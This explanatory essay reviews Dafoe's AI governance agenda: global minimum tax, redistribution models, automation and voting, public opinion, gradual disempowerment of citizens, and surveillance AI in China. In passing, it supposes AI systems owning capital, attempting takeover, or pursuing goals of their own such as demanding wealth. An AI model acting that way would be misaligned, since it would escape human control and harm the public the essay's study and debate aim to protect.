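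In June 2025, after objections from the US government, the G7 countries proposed exempting American companies from part of the global minimum tax. More than 145 countries agreed to the exemption in January 2026, according to the US Treasury's *Treasury Secures Agreement to Exempt U.S.-Headquartered Companies from Biden Global Tax Plan*. EY (2026) explains that groups with a US parent are exempt from the income inclusion rule and the undertaxed profits rule for financial years that begin in 2026 or later. They remain subject to domestic top-up taxes abroad and to the minimum taxes in US law.

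The exemption changes what a haven gains by dropping its domestic top-up tax. If it drops the tax on a German firm, Germany collects the 10 points and the haven loses the revenue. If it drops the tax on an American firm, no third country can collect it, and the firm keeps whatever the US does not claim. When the G7 announced its plan, Bloomberg Government's *Global Minimum Tax in Limbo Following Bessent, G7 Agreement* pointed out that some countries would have less reason to keep charging 15%. The revenue forecasts from Ireland and the smaller havens suggest that they have not changed course so far.

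Other countries lose revenue directly. The British committee estimated that the exemption costs Britain about £600 million a year and leaves £1.6 billion, so Britain loses more than a quarter of what it would have collected.

How much the gap matters depends on the US tax system, which can be stricter than Pillar Two in practice, according to Bloomberg Government's *US’ Global Minimum Tax Carveout Is an Illusion of Sovereignty*. The exemption also lasts only as long as the other countries judge American rules to be adequate. But the minimum tax on American AI firms' profits now depends largely on the US government. Those profits are a large part of what Dafoe had in mind, since Google alone holds about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, according to *The Compute Coalition*.

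Speck also worries that countries barred from competing on tax rates may compete through tax incentives and lighter regulation instead. Scrapping a privacy law to attract AI firms would be an example.

A tax based on where the customers are would be harder to escape, because a firm can't move its customers. The 2021 agreement included such a plan, Pillar One, which was to give the right to tax more than $100 billion of profit a year to the countries where companies sell their products. Five years later, Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy* reported that countries were still asking the OECD for a plan to continue work on taxing the digital economy. Global tax agreements are possible but slow, so they suit Dafoe's slow scenarios much better than a world in which AI transforms the economy within a few years.

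### Korinek's list of policy challenges

Governments also have to decide what to tax at home and how to distribute the revenue. Korinek lists eight challenges that human-level AI would pose for economic policy: income distribution, education, political stability, macroeconomic policy, antitrust, intellectual property, the environment and global governance. His list includes many of the agenda's topics, but is written for economists and finance ministries.

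Redistribution comes first on the list because existing welfare systems depend on work. People earn pensions through decades of employment, qualify for unemployment benefits by losing a job, and in many countries get health insurance through an employer. Governments also get much of their revenue from taxes on labor, so if wages fell sharply, they would have to pay more people while collecting less. Korinek expects governments to shift towards taxing capital, including AI-related assets, or towards new kinds of value-added tax.

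He thinks there would be enough money for redistribution. In one of his scenarios, AI can do all human work within 20 years, wages collapse shortly before that point, and the economy ends up growing by 18% a year. A small share of the extra output would be enough to compensate every worker who lost out, although he warns that the politics could be difficult. In another scenario, wages collapse after a burst of automation but later recover, because people are still needed for some tasks and capital keeps accumulating. During a collapse, a government could not easily tell which scenario it was in, so it would not know whether to plan for temporary support or a permanent income.

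### Comparing the proposals

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) compares the main redistribution proposals in a single model. It defines transformative AI more narrowly than Dafoe does, as AI that lets machines do every economically valuable task better than people.

In the model, production needs both physical capital (machines, including computers and robots) and cognitive work, which either people or AI software can supply. More of one is of little use without more of the other. Its assumptions are that AI improves faster than human skills, that firms keep adding physical capital, and that ownership stays as concentrated as it is now unless a government intervenes. The US Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything), is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth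 and above 0.9 for publicly traded stock.

The comparison covers three main scenarios:

- **AI as a tool.** People remain necessary for all cognitive work. Inequality rises for a while and then falls back towards its earlier level.
- **Partial automation.** AI does some essential tasks alone, and people move to the others, where they are scarce and well paid. The rise in inequality may last longer, but it also fades.
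- **Full automation.** AI can do every essential task. Labor's share of income falls towards zero, and nearly everything goes to the owners of physical capital.

In the last scenario, the income share of AI software also falls towards zero. Software is easy to copy onto any available computer, so computers and robots become the scarce part of production and their owners collect the income. Growiec and colleagues also describe economies in which AI systems own capital themselves, but for the policy comparison they assume that people avoid a complete takeover.

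The table gives their long-run results, which have the same direction in all three scenarios. "Basic income" is an equal, unconditional cash payment to everyone. "Basic capital" gives everyone an equal right to part of the income from capital, for example through a public fund that owns shares.

| Policy | Inequality in what people own | Inequality of income |
|---|---|---|
| Basic capital | Lower | Lower |
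| Tax on capital or computing power, to fund a basic income | Unchanged | Lower |
| Sale of permits for computers and robots, to fund a basic income | Unchanged | Lower |
| Tax on energy or land, to fund a basic income | Unchanged | Somewhat lower |
| Tax on consumption, to fund a basic income | Unchanged | Somewhat lower |
| Tax on the use of AI software, to fund a basic income | Unchanged | Unchanged |

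Suppose that under full automation one person has a capital income of 200 and another has none. A 50% tax collects 100 and pays 50 to each, so their incomes become 150 and 50. Each person is now half as far from the average of 100. In general, such a tax at rate *τ* multiplies the variance of incomes, the paper's measure of inequality, by (1 − *τ*)², which is a quarter here. A public fund that owned half the capital and paid equal dividends would produce the same incomes.

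The model shows the direction of each effect but not its size, so it doesn't answer Dafoe's question of how much capital would leave a country that imposed the tax.

### Objections to each proposal

The usual objections to a basic income are that it costs too much and that people would stop working. Trials have generally found that it has little effect on how much people work and improves their well-being and income security, but no country has made such a scheme permanent. In the model, much depends on how a government raises the money. The payment also has to rise with capital income, or it will become trivial in a fast-growing economy. The owners of capital would have a strong incentive to lobby for a slower increase.

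The main problem with **taxes on capital or computing power** is that firms can avoid them by putting their assets in other countries. The tax that works best in the model falls on physical hardware, which is harder to move than software profits once installed, but firms may build their next data center elsewhere. *Plan A*, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would instead sell permits before anyone builds the hardware. That makes evasion harder, but the plan relies on countries agreeing to cap their total production of robots and computing power, which is much more ambitious than a minimum tax.

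Land and energy taxes are hard to escape, since land can't be moved abroad and electricity is easy to meter. However, natural resources earn less than 5% of all income, so the tax base may be too small for a long time. Consumption taxes do little to discourage investment and could raise much of the revenue needed during a transition, but they usually take a larger share of income from the poor than from the rich. They would also raise too little if machines came to use a large part of output for purposes other than human consumption.

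A **tax on the use of AI software**, often called a token tax after the units of text that language models process, does worst in the comparison. It could reduce inequality at first, but the income it taxes shrinks over time, and firms can manipulate the price of software more easily than the rent on a machine. This result is less secure than the others because it assumes that income roughly follows what each input contributes to production, and a few firms with lasting control of the best models could charge far more than their models contribute.

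Basic capital ranks highest because it changes who owns the machines. Growiec and colleagues speculate that it would also give owners less reason to hide or move their capital than a high yearly tax would. But if a government gets the shares by making firms hand them over, the owners may try to leave first, much as they would to avoid a tax. One proposal addresses this by basing each firm's contribution on its sales within the country. The government would also have to bar people from selling their stakes, or ownership would soon become concentrated again.

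These policies do little for a country whose computers and AI services are foreign-owned. Growiec and colleagues point out that inequality within such a country may even fall as the income goes abroad, but only because the country as a whole is poorer. Korinek expects developing countries to be hit especially hard, since many of them compete on cheap labor. A national government can tax people who gain from AI to compensate those who lose, but countries have no established way to do this between themselves on a large scale, apart from voluntary promises by AI firms to share their profits.

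## Inequality, public opinion and citizens' political power

A government that could tax the owners of machines and share out the money might not choose to. In a democracy, the pressure to do so usually comes from voters. The agenda therefore also raises the questions of whether economic change would alter the form of government and how the public would react to AI.

Dafoe gives inequality and government only two sentences (section 4.1.1), noting that a large literature exists and recommending that researchers review it and apply its lessons. He says more about why forms of government matter for extreme risks. Domestic trends could affect whether democracy lasts, what the American and Chinese governments are like when they make important decisions about AI, and which global institutions are feasible.

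Dafoe's main example of public reactions (section 4.3) is Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union launched in 1957. American intelligence agencies knew about Soviet progress, and the Eisenhower administration tried to persuade people that the launch was not significant. The public was alarmed anyway. Within months the government had reoriented its technology policy and created ARPA, the military research agency now called DARPA. Dafoe concludes that public opinion does not simply follow elite opinion, and he worries that a similar shock could lead to hasty regulation of AI. His slides for a 2019 talk, published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), list "Fearful backlash; clumsy policy" among the political challenges from near-term AI.

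Dafoe suggests two ways to anticipate such reactions. Researchers can ask people how they would respond to imagined scenarios, or study groups that have already experienced what may later happen to many others, such as losing work to machines.

### Automation and voting

Dafoe cites three studies of people and places affected or threatened by earlier kinds of automation. Stefan Thewissen and David Rueda found, using survey data from 17 European countries between 2002 and 2012, that people whose jobs were easier to automate were more supportive of redistribution. Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig found that people more exposed to automation in 15 European democracies were more supportive of nationalist and radical-right parties. Carl Frey, Chinchih Chen and Thor Berger found that US electoral districts more exposed to automation gave Donald Trump more support in 2016.

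Thewissen and Rueda's finding is about opinions, and about the risk of automation rather than actual job loss. People in automatable jobs may also differ from others in pay or education, which affect views on redistribution. The American study compares places, so it can't show who changed their vote. Displaced factory workers may have moved towards Trump, and so may shopkeepers who lost customers when the factory cut staff. Those districts could also have had other problems, such as competition from imports.

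If the results are right, people who want more redistribution don't necessarily vote for parties that promise it. A worker can favor higher benefits and still choose a nationalist party because of its position on trade or immigration. Dafoe expected AI monopolies to become a target of demands for redistribution, but those demands could appear in surveys without having much effect on elections.

It is also unclear how far these findings apply to AI. Higher-paid workers tend to be more exposed to language models, and the clearest decline in hiring so far is among young people in office jobs. A graduate who can't find a first job may react differently from a machine operator who loses a job at fifty.

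### Surveys of opinion on AI

GovAI did study public opinion. Zhang and Dafoe (2019) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,000 American adults about workplace automation, international cooperation, the importance of various governance challenges, and their trust in different organizations to develop and regulate AI. In their report, which GovAI (2019) published, they point out that public sentiment has shaped American policy on immigration, trade and climate change, and they expect the public's influence on AI policy to grow. They aimed for breadth over depth, so the survey is more useful as a baseline than as a guide to how people would react to a crisis.

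In 2025, GovAI's *What does the public think about AI* brought together academic research, polls and a new database of opinion studies. Schiff, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, describe people in the United States and Britain as more concerned than optimistic overall, though opinion is still changing. They also point to a lack of research that tracks attitudes over time. Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025), in *How People Around the World View AI*, found that people internationally were more concerned than excited, and that they trusted their own countries and the EU to regulate AI more than they trusted the United States or China.

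Quinnipiac University (2026) provides a recent comparison over time. It asked Americans whether AI would do more harm or more good in their day-to-day lives:

| Answer | April 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| More harm than good | 44% | 55% |
| More good than harm | 38% | 34% |
| No opinion | 18% | 11% |

The share expecting harm rose by 11 points in under a year. The share with no opinion fell by 7 points and the share expecting good fell by 4, so much of the change may come from people forming an opinion for the first time. The survey also found that 51% of respondents thought AI was developing faster than they had expected.

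Whether this concern divides people by party depends on the question asked. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025 and concluded that AI is not a polarized issue. Two months earlier, the University of South Carolina's *AI Global Public Opinion Tracker* (2025) found sharp divides over government intervention. Both findings can be right, because people may share a worry about AI but disagree about what the government should do. The disagreement over intervention matters more for Dafoe's question of whether regulating or taxing AI companies will become a campaign issue.

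The South Carolina survey also found that 57% of Americans expect AI to widen the gap between workers with technical skills and those without, and that one in three think it does more harm than good to democracy. But these surveys don't measure votes, and someone who gives both answers may still choose a candidate for reasons unrelated to AI.

The surveys also don't help much in predicting how the public would react to a Sputnik moment. Asking Americans about satellites in the summer of 1957 would probably have been a poor guide to how they felt that October, after Sputnik's launch. The 2026 figures do suggest that people would already be inclined to expect harm when a shock came.

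### Structural risk

In section 4.3, Dafoe worries that the public might push governments into bad policies. A good deal of later work addresses the opposite concern, that ordinary people will lose all influence over governments. This could happen without anyone plotting it, which makes the risk hard to fit into the usual categories.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, had proposed a category that fits it better. People usually divided the risks into misuse, where someone uses AI for a malicious purpose, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe added structural risks, which come from how a technology changes the situation people and organizations face. GovAI's summary of the article gives the example of nuclear deterrence. If AI made it easy to find submarines that carry nuclear missiles, both sides might worry about losing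 theirs in a surprise attack and become readier to strike first. This could happen with the detection systems working as designed, even if neither side wanted a war.

The same reasoning applies to jobs. A firm that replaces its staff with cheaper software isn't misusing the software or having an accident. But if every firm and government office does the same, the country could stop depending on its people.

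### The loss of citizens' bargaining power

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this combined effect could permanently deprive humanity of control over its own institutions, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power. They make the case for the economy, for culture and for states. The part about states comes down to four steps:

1. Governments serve their citizens partly because they need them to work, pay taxes and fight.
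2. AI will be able to do the work, generate the tax revenue and do much of the fighting.
3. Competition between states will push governments to replace people with AI.
4. Once governments need people less, they have less reason to protect their rights and welfare, so both will weaken.

For the first step, Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive as they came to depend on their populations. A government that needs skilled workers has a reason to build schools, and one that needs a motivated army has a reason to grant political rights. In South Korea and Taiwan, autocratic governments invested in education, and both countries became democracies within about two generations. David Duvenaud, a co-author, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that "life can only get so bad when you're needed." Kulveit and colleagues suggest that states'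 dependence on their people may do more than elections to keep governments in line with what people want.

The second step follows from the shift of income from labor to capital described earlier. If AI produces most of a country's output, most of its tax revenue will come from the profits. Soldiers and police officers can refuse orders, and a government can't easily mistreat the families they come from, but automated forces would remove both limits. None of this has happened yet on any scale. Kulveit and colleagues say labor's share of American income has been remarkably stable, at around 60% for over a century, which is hard to reconcile with Dafoe's statement that it was already falling.

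The third step works like tax competition. A country that keeps human soldiers, officials and regulators may fall behind one that doesn't, so a government could replace people even if it would rather not. AI officials would also be cheaper and less likely to be corrupt, which is attractive in any country.

The fourth step could happen while elections continue. Politicians might still make the decisions but rely on AI systems to advise them on which laws to pass, draft those laws and explain existing ones. Public services could improve for a time. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, in which people live comfortably but have less and less influence. In absolute disempowerment, people also lose basic freedoms and may struggle to meet their basic needs.

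The historical claim in the first step is the least certain. The essay *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* argues that industrialization gave citizens unusual leverage, but it acknowledges that historians have no single accepted theory of what caused democracy. Culture and ideas probably mattered too. If they were the main causes, a fall in the value of labor would be less dangerous.

### An earlier version of the argument

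Ben Garfinkel of GovAI had made a similar argument with more attention to what elites stand to lose. He began by pointing out that states have existed for about five thousand years and nearly all were dictatorships, while democracy has been common for only about two hundred. Social trends of that length have often reversed.

Garfinkel then used a theory from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in which elites share power when they expect to lose more by refusing. Suppose the elite would lose 100 in a successful revolt and 20 by sharing power. If a revolt has a 30% chance of success, their expected loss from refusing is 30, so they share. If the chance is 5%, the expected loss is 5, so they don't. In general, they share power when *pL* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the chance that a revolt succeeds, *L* is the loss from a successful revolt and *C* is the loss from sharing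 power.

Industrialization increased *p*, because workers gathered in cities, where they could organize, and states came to rely on mass armies. It also lowered *C*, because people are less likely to demand the break-up of a car factory than of a large estate, and because employers benefit from publicly funded schools. Garfinkel expects automation to undo both changes. Strikes would lose their force, and governments could suppress protests with machines. People living on welfare payments would have strong reason to demand a large share of the elite's wealth, and educating them would no longer make the elite richer.

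He cautions that such theories are very hard to confirm and that this one leaves out culture. In Kulveit and colleagues' *Gradual Disempowerment*, neglect is enough for citizens to lose power. This theory adds a reason for elites to resist democracy actively.

### Oil states and pensioners

Some governments already have a large income that doesn't depend on their citizens' labor, though no country has yet automated most of its work. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of rentier states, which rely on outside income such as oil revenue. Citizens who pay little tax participate less in politics, and the government can use the oil money to keep the army and the social elite loyal. Saudi Arabia fits this description well.

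Norway is the obvious counterexample, since it is both a major oil exporter and one of the world's most secure democracies. It had universal suffrage for decades before it found oil, which suggests that oil money does less damage to an established democracy. But Norway also taxes wages heavily and needs its workers, so it has never faced the situation Kulveit and colleagues describe. Established democracies aren't always safe, either. Oil-rich Venezuela had held competitive elections for forty years before Hugo Chávez and Nicolás Maduro dismantled its democracy.

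The Gulf monarchies also complicate the argument. Their citizens have little political power but receive generous benefits and often government jobs, so welfare can survive without rights. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners do most of the work but have fewer rights than citizens, whose labor the economy needs less. Useful work therefore doesn't bring power by itself. An employer can send one foreign worker home and hire another, so workers' power depends on whether they are hard to replace and able to organize. This weakens the historical claim but isn't reassuring, because AI would make nearly everybody easy to replace.

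Pensioners are a better example for optimists. They don't work or serve in the army, yet governments in rich democracies spend heavily on them and are usually afraid to cut their pensions. Their power comes from voting, which shows that people don't have to be economically useful to have political influence.

However, people whose work is needed protect pensioners. Today's workers expect to grow old, so they have a reason to defend pensions, and taking the vote away from the old would alarm everybody else. If hardly anyone worked, there would be no such group to protect the rest. Pensioners' power therefore depends on elections that the government has other reasons to keep.

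Broader historical evidence has a similar limitation. The rich democracies it covers also needed their workers, so it can't show whether wealth would protect a democracy that didn't. *Why Democracies Survive* (2022) finds that between 1920 and 2019 a high level of economic development helped to sustain democracy, and that democracies more often survived backsliding than broke down after it. *Is democracy in danger?* (2021) estimates an extremely low risk of breakdown for the United States. These findings are good reasons not to expect democracy to collapse in ordinary conditions.

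### Are votes enough?

In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) defend markets and democracy against this kind of pessimism. One of their arguments uses selectorate theory, which explains leaders' spending by the number of supporters they need to stay in power.

Suppose the leader of a country of 100 people has a budget of 100. She can divide it among her supporters or spend it on a public good, such as clean air, that is worth 5 to every person. A dictator who needs 5 supporters can give each of them 20, so he ignores clean air. An elected leader who needs 51 supporters could give each of them only about 2, so the public good is the better way to win them over. This calculation doesn't depend on whether voters have jobs, so elected leaders should keep providing public goods even if nobody works.

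This is a strong reply to the idea that elected governments would stop caring about people they don't need, but a weaker reply to Garfinkel, because it assumes the size of the winning coalition is fixed. A leader who could stay in power with 5 supporters instead of 51 would have a lot to gain from shrinking the coalition.

Goldstein and Salib address this with the same theory as Garfinkel. When the poor threaten to revolt, the rich can offer them money but may take it back once the danger has passed. The poor know this, so they may revolt anyway. Giving them the vote is a more credible promise because revoking it takes either broad consent or a coup. The poor should therefore keep the vote for at least a while after the threat has passed.

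Goldstein and Salib accept that elites would have no special incentive to redistribute if the risk of revolution fell to zero, but they doubt it will fall that far. Cheap and powerful new weapons might make it easier for ordinary citizens to threaten a government, and AI agents with goals of their own might demand a share of the wealth. Neither possibility is very comforting, because a government that fears armed citizens may watch them more closely, and AI agents that demand wealth for themselves may not seek any for people.

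The vote is probably enough to protect citizens as long as it is hard to take away. Goldstein and Salib give good reasons to think this protection could last long after citizens' labor is no longer needed, but they don't show that it would last indefinitely.

### Would everyone lose power?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, accepts that states may lose their incentive to look after citizens but disputes that all humans would lose power. Somebody will own the machines, and if AI systems earn no wages, all the income will go to those owners. The heads of governments and AI companies are also few enough to coordinate, and they could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control. On this view, extreme concentration of power in a small group is more likely, unless the AI systems are misaligned.

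Kulveit replied in the comments that ownership is less secure than it looks. Property rights depend on a state to enforce them, so the owners would depend on the state more than they do now. Income can also belong to someone in name only. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue for His Majesty, but the king no longer decides how much to collect or how to spend it. Another commenter objected that English kings did not lose their power gradually and peacefully. One was executed and another was deposed, and their successors gave way partly because they remembered this.

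The objection seems right about the most likely outcome, since the paper gives few concrete examples of how the last people with real power would lose it. The difference is small for most citizens, who lose their influence either way, and the concern in section 4.1 of the agenda was a shift of power from publics to elites.

The dispute affects which remedies make sense. Kulveit and colleagues warn that redistribution by the state can make the political problem worse, because people who live on government payments depend on the government without contributing to it. To avoid this, the notes suggest that the state give everyone a sum from taxes on AI, require them by law to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. People would then have an income that no government has to renew each year. The idea resembles the basic capital proposal from the debate on redistribution, but adds a political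 advantage to the economic one. As Kulveit's reply implies, though, a government could still stop enforcing people's property rights over these investments.

### Would people resist?

All of these scenarios take time, which should give the public a chance to object. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes gradual scenarios for leaving that out. He argues that feedback in *Gradual Disempowerment* only makes the problem worse, as companies use money to influence politics and then gain more money. He expects feedback in the other direction too, as people organize, strike or demand bans. Bank customers can ruin a sound bank by believing that it is about to fail. He expects people to respond in the same way to what they believe AI is about to do, so the greatest disruption might come before the technology they fear.

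That recalls Dafoe's Sputnik example, but here public alarm is a possible safeguard. The Quinnipiac figures give Jedlička some support, because the share of Americans who expect harm rose well before anything like mass unemployment. Kulveit and colleagues consider the objection that people would notice and coordinate, and answer that the pressures reinforce each other, so companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to influence both politicians and public opinion. Replying to another critic, Duvenaud adds that races to the bottom would remain hard to avoid even if AI systems faithfully served their users, because competition operates on so many levels.

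People have more power if they object while employers and armies still need them, because they can strike or refuse to serve as well as vote. A movement that waits until most of the work is gone will have little power beyond its votes, and by then its government may be much better able to watch and control it.

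## Surveillance, repression and persuasion

Citizens have to organize to defend their political power, and a government can stop them more easily if it sees them organizing. In sections 4.1.2 to 4.1.4 of the agenda, less than two pages in total, Dafoe asks how much AI would help governments do this, and how it might help citizens.

### How a dictatorship could become hard to remove

Dafoe doesn't set out robust totalitarianism as a single argument, but these sections contain the steps of one:

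1. People give away a great deal of information without meaning to. Their searches, emails, phone locations and faces on camera may soon be enough to work out how they behave, what they intend and whom they know.
2. A state with this information can profile individuals, map their social networks and disrupt groups that work against it.
3. Autonomous weapons let a dictator use force without the consent of officers and soldiers, who have historically been one check on leaders.
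4. Persuasion that works on a large scale shifts still more power to the state.

Maps of social networks matter because one known opponent can lead to many others. *Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance* (Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford, 2016) gives an example based on phone records. If the average person contacts 30 others, a search three calls out from one suspect takes in 30 × 30 × 30 = 27,000 people. Nearly all of them have nothing to do with the suspect (two customers of the same pizza place are only two calls apart), so they have to be sorted through, which human analysts can do for a limited number of suspects but software could do for far more.

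Even with cheaper and more effective repression, a dictatorship would be robust only if it could also survive other threats, such as a coup by the ruler's own generals, defeat in war, or the ruler's death with no agreed successor.

Dafoe also sees possible benefits. Countries could use close monitoring to check that others are keeping an agreement on AI, or to stop anyone from building a technology that could destroy the world. Surveillance could make officials more accountable, and cryptography could reduce the usual conflict between security and privacy. AI might also help citizens by advising them and making it easier for them to act together.

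### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The best evidence that AI helps a state disrupt opposition comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combines news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with nearly 3 million government purchasing contracts and a list of 7,837 Chinese firms that make facial recognition software. It compares prefectures, the administrative districts below provinces, from one quarter to the next.

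Local police buy more facial recognition software after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture is one standard deviation higher (a measure of how much it typically varies), purchases in the next quarter are about 0.2 standard deviations higher. The increase comes mainly in the quarter after the unrest and then fades, so the police seem to be reacting to it. They also buy more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying the software, police departments hire fewer people, and a larger share of recruits work at desks, which suggests they use the software.

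It is harder to find out whether the software reduces unrest. Police buy it where they expect unrest, so the places with the most facial recognition could have the most protests even if it works. Beraja and colleagues address this problem by using the weather, which police can't influence but which can make unrest more likely, for instance by affecting how hard it is to gather. They used a statistical procedure to pick, from 18 weather measures and their combinations, those that best predicted local unrest at times when there was also unrest elsewhere in China. They then checked whether weather favorable to unrest led to less of it in prefectures that had already bought more facial recognition.

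A one-standard-deviation increase in the stock of police AI reduced the effect of favorable weather by about a quarter, so weather that would normally bring eight additional incidents would bring about six. The effect fell by half when police had bought both the software and high-resolution cameras, but cameras alone made no clear difference.

AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no similar effect, which makes it less likely that the result only reflects better-run prefectures having more AI. The result also hardly changes after accounting for police hiring. But the stock of AI, unlike the weather, is not random, so something else about these police forces could still contribute. The estimate is also imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from almost no reduction to a reduction of about half.

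Beraja and colleagues also found that firms that won a police contract after local unrest released about 49% more software over the next two years, including products for ordinary businesses, and became three times as likely to start exporting. Dafoe's argument doesn't include this effect. Spending on repression helped to pay for better technology, which the state could then buy, although economists usually expect dictatorships to discourage innovation because firms fear that the state will seize what they build.

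These results are good evidence that surveillance AI can reduce street unrest, at least in a state that already had a large police force and little tolerance for opposition. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI. Facial recognition can identify who was at a protest, but it doesn't show what they intend to do next. The study therefore supports the claim that a state can use AI to disrupt its opponents, but Dafoe's suggestion that passive data will reveal people's intentions remains largely conjecture.

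### Sales of surveillance technology abroad

The same four economists later collected data on 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021 in which firms from 36 countries sold surveillance AI to buyers in 136 (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*). China had the most export deals (250), followed by the United States (215).

Autocracies and weak democracies are more likely than mature democracies to import surveillance AI from China, even after accounting for their imports of other advanced technology. They are especially likely to do so in years of domestic unrest. They are not more likely to import robots, drones and other advanced products in those years, and mature democracies are not more likely to import surveillance AI during unrest.

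Mature democracies also buy the technology. Among the larger economies in the data, they averaged 18 import deals each, compared with between 8 and 9 for the other countries. They bought more from American firms and less from Chinese ones. A count of deals is a poor guide to repression, because governments can use the same camera system to find car thieves or demonstrators.

In autocracies and weak democracies, purchases of surveillance AI from China during unrest coincided with a wider decline in the quality of political institutions, whereas Beraja and colleagues found no decline in electoral institutions when mature democracies bought the same technology. The most likely explanation is that governments already tightening their control buy surveillance AI as one tool among several. That is worrying for countries with weak institutions, but it doesn't support the claim that the technology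 turns secure democracies into dictatorships.

### Searching data without reading it

Dafoe's most concrete idea for protecting privacy is a suggestion in a footnote that the police could search encrypted data for evidence of crime. A small example shows how this can work.

Suppose the police want to know which phones were near both of two bank robberies. Company A recorded phones 12, 35 and 48 near the first, and company B recorded phones 20, 35 and 61 near the second. Neither company wants to reveal its customers. A picks a secret number, 7, and B picks 11. Each company multiplies its own list by its secret number and sends the result to the other, which multiplies it by its own secret number.

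| | Original list | After one secret number | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 12, 35, 48 | 84, 245, 336 | 924, 2695, 3696 |
| Company B | 20, 35, 61 | 220, 385, 671 | 1540, 2695, 4697 |

The order of multiplication doesn't matter, so a phone on both lists ends up as the same number. The companies see that 2695 appears twice, divide it by both secret numbers and identify phone 35 to the police. The police learn nothing about the other four phones. Multiplication is too easy to undo, so real systems use operations that are very hard to reverse without the key.

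Segal and colleagues built a full version based on a real investigation. The FBI had collected records of about 150,000 phone users near three banks and found one phone that had been at every robbery. Its owner was one of the robbers, but the FBI also had the numbers of nearly 150,000 bystanders. In the encrypted version, several government agencies each hold a key and none can read the records alone. If the search returns many more matches than expected, any agency can stop the process by deleting its key. A test with 150,000 records took 10.5 minutes, so this kind of search was practical two years before the agenda appeared.

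However, the protection works only if at least one agency is willing to refuse. In a dictatorship, all the agencies probably answer to the same ruler. Segal and colleagues treat the rule of law and democratic control as preconditions for their system.

A government could also use this kind of encrypted search against its opponents. If the records came from three protests instead of three banks, the search would identify everyone who attended all three, while protecting the privacy of people who happened to be nearby. Encryption can keep the government from learning more than the search is meant to reveal, but the government still chooses what to search for.

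The law has to limit what police can search for. *Filtered Dragnets and the Anti-Authoritarian Fourth Amendment* (2024), an article on American constitutional law, proposes that courts accept such searches only if the police conduct them evenhandedly, and accept the resulting arrests only if the misconduct is serious enough to deserve imprisonment. A search for peaceful protesters would fail the second test. The rule would help only where courts can overrule the police.

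### GovAI's work on privacy

Dafoe's 2019 slides, published by the Future of Life Institute, still listed "Surveillance and control" and "Influence" among the domestic questions. GovAI's main work on surveillance appeared in 2020 and mostly concerned the possibility that good design could protect privacy.

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020), which Dafoe and Garfinkel co-wrote, generalized the idea. A system has structured transparency if it enforces rules about who can know what, when they can know it and what they can do with it. A secret ballot is an old example, since everyone learns the result but nobody learns how anyone else voted. A bomb-sniffing dog is another, because it can show that a bag is safe without revealing what is inside.

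Three problems usually make it hard to share information safely. People who share information can't control what others do with the copy. They often have to share more than they want to, as when a driver's license shows a bartender the customer's address as well as her age. An overseer could prevent misuse, but would need access to the same information and could misuse it too.

Trask and colleagues divide the solution into five components, and use a letter to illustrate them.

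| Component | What it provides | In a letter |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | Others can process information without seeing it | The envelope |
| Output privacy | The recipient can't work out additional facts from the result | Leaving sensitive details out |
| Input verification | The recipient can check where the information came from | The signature |
| Output verification | The recipient can check that the processing was correct | A wax seal that shows nobody has tampered with the letter |
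| Flow governance | The people concerned have a guarantee that the agreed use won't change | A safe whose combination only the recipient knows |

The phone search relies mainly on input privacy, because the agencies compare records they can't read, and on flow governance, because each agency can stop the search. Output verification could help with the problem of the overseer. For example, an auditor could test whether a bank's credit scores discriminate against some group without seeing the customers' records or the bank's formula.

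Trask and colleagues acknowledge that these tools can serve bad ends. A company could analyze people's online activity in perfectly encrypted form and still use the results to manipulate them. Trask and colleagues also ask for whom an "ideal" flow of information is ideal, which is the most important question for Dafoe's worry about dictators, but they leave the answer to others.

*Contact tracing apps can help stop coronavirus. But they can hurt privacy* (Shevlane, Garfinkel and Dafoe, April 2020) explained a system that Apple and Google had proposed during the pandemic. Phones that came close to each other would exchange temporary pseudonyms over Bluetooth. Somebody who tested positive would upload the pseudonyms their phone had recently used, and other phones would check these against the pseudonyms they had received. The central database would contain only meaningless pseudonyms, so no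 government could use it to reconstruct people's movements.

Shevlane and colleagues acknowledged limits. The security researcher Ross Anderson doubted that enough people would join a voluntary system, and expected many false alarms. Some measures, such as an app that sends the police to the home of anyone who breaks quarantine, are intrusive however well engineers design them. Shevlane and colleagues expected countries where people trust the government more to handle such conflicts better.

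Garfinkel also made a broader case for optimism in a blog post that GovAI (2020) lists among that year's work. He distinguished between social privacy, from family, friends and neighbors, and institutional privacy, from governments and companies. Social privacy has grown over the past two centuries as people moved into larger homes and became able to look things up without asking anyone, but institutional privacy has declined. Garfinkel thought that the gain had probably outweighed the loss for most people, and that encrypted computing might eventually reverse some of the decline.

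His case is compatible with Dafoe's. A dictatorship needs to know about its opponents, and it makes little difference to the secret police whether those opponents can keep secrets from their neighbors. Better technology also removes only one reason for collecting data, which is that an institution needs it to provide a service. A ruler who wants the data for its own sake has no reason to adopt the encrypted version.

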